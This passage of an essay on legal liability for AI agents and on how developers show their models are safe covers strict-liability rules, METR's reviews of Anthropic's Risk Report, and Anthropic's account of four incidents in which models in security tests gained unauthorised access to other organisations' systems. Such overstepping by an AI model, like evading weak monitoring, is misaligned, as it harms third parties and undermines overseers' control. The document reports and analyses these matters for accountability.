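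She still has to prove that the agent sent the document. Strict liability for the agent's actions alone would not settle the dispute over the fourth email, because a person may have used the agent's account. Making the firm liable for any document sent from that account would settle it.

| Rule | What the client has to prove | Effect of a missing approval record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness, causation and loss | She may be unable to prove carelessness |
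| Expert group's presumption | Everything except what the missing record would have shown | The court presumes that nobody gave approval |
| Liability as for an employee | That the agent's conduct fell below the required standard and caused the loss | She may be unable to prove poor conduct |
| Strict liability for the agent | That the agent caused the loss | None |

The expert group would reserve strict liability for technology that may typically cause significant harm, for example in public places. Drones and delivery robots would qualify, but smart-home appliances normally would not. Bertolini and Episcopo find this distinction unconvincing, since a smart-home system could burn down a house with guests inside. They add that software with no moving parts, such as a trading program or a diagnostic tool, can also do severe harm. The same is true of an agent that emails legal documents, which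 could ruin a client by leaking them.

For technology outside the strict rule, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that operators should answer for an autonomous system as they would for a human assistant doing the same job. The court would judge the system by the standard for human assistants until machines outperform them, and after that by the performance of comparable technology. This seems to suit office agents well. If a firm would be liable for an employee's careless email, it should also be liable when its software sends one. The court would also not need to decide whether the software had a motive.

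The group would place strict liability on whoever has more control over the risk. This may be the "frontend operator", which decides to use the technology and benefits from it, or the "backend operator", which continuously defines its features and provides essential support. Zhao's firm decides who can receive its documents and who approves them, so it has more control over this risk. With a consumer assistant, the developer should pay if it sets the permissions, the updates and the log, while the user can do little more than type a request.

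Strict liability makes even careful operators pay for accidents. In the earlier example, an operator who took the $300 precaution would still pay $200 on average for the remaining accidents. A firm with insurance could bear that, but it would be harder on a small charity. The group suggested compulsory insurance where harm is frequent or severe and operators may be unable to pay.

Operators would also have less reason to record approvals, but they would still want records of who sent an email, since these could prove that their agent did not send it. A regulator that wanted approval records for other reasons, such as preventing future leaks, would have to require them separately.

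### When a developer has to show that its own models are safe

Deciding whether a model is safe to keep using is a different problem from compensating a client. The developer holds most of the evidence, and outsiders may see only what it chooses to show them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tries to show that its models are safe to keep using. Part of the report concerns *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, unknown misalignment across all situations is very unlikely.

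Anthropic rated the risk as "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the rating was "very low" in February, and Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

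Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

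Anthropic met its burden of proof on the balance of probabilities, since the reviewers thought its conclusion more likely right than wrong, but not if it had to rule out serious misalignment with confidence. Incomplete evidence did not lead the reviewers to presume that the models were misaligned, but they did not treat the lack of evidence as reassuring either. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable.

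The withheld examples made the developer's monitoring look worse, which is a small piece of evidence for viewing a developer's omissions with suspicion. But developers can have other reasons for withholding information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much wider access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

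METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. This is a useful compromise for sensitive logs because readers learn that something is missing and hear from someone who has seen it. Such a reviewer can also disagree with the developer in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

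A developer can also overlook evidence that it already has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during security tests. The search found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outsider relying on the first search would have believed there were only three incidents.

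The incidents also show how hard it can be to divide responsibility even when the records survive. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Whatever the models' aims were, the owners of the affected systems did not choose the partner, the test or the model, so they should not have to show which of these failed before receiving compensation.

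If the burden of proof falls on a developer, the rule must also state clearly what the developer has to prove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Outsiders can test the claim that "the risk is low" only if the developer also specifies which harms it means, over what period, and what evidence would prove the claim wrong, much as Zhao's firm had to do with its promise of human approval.
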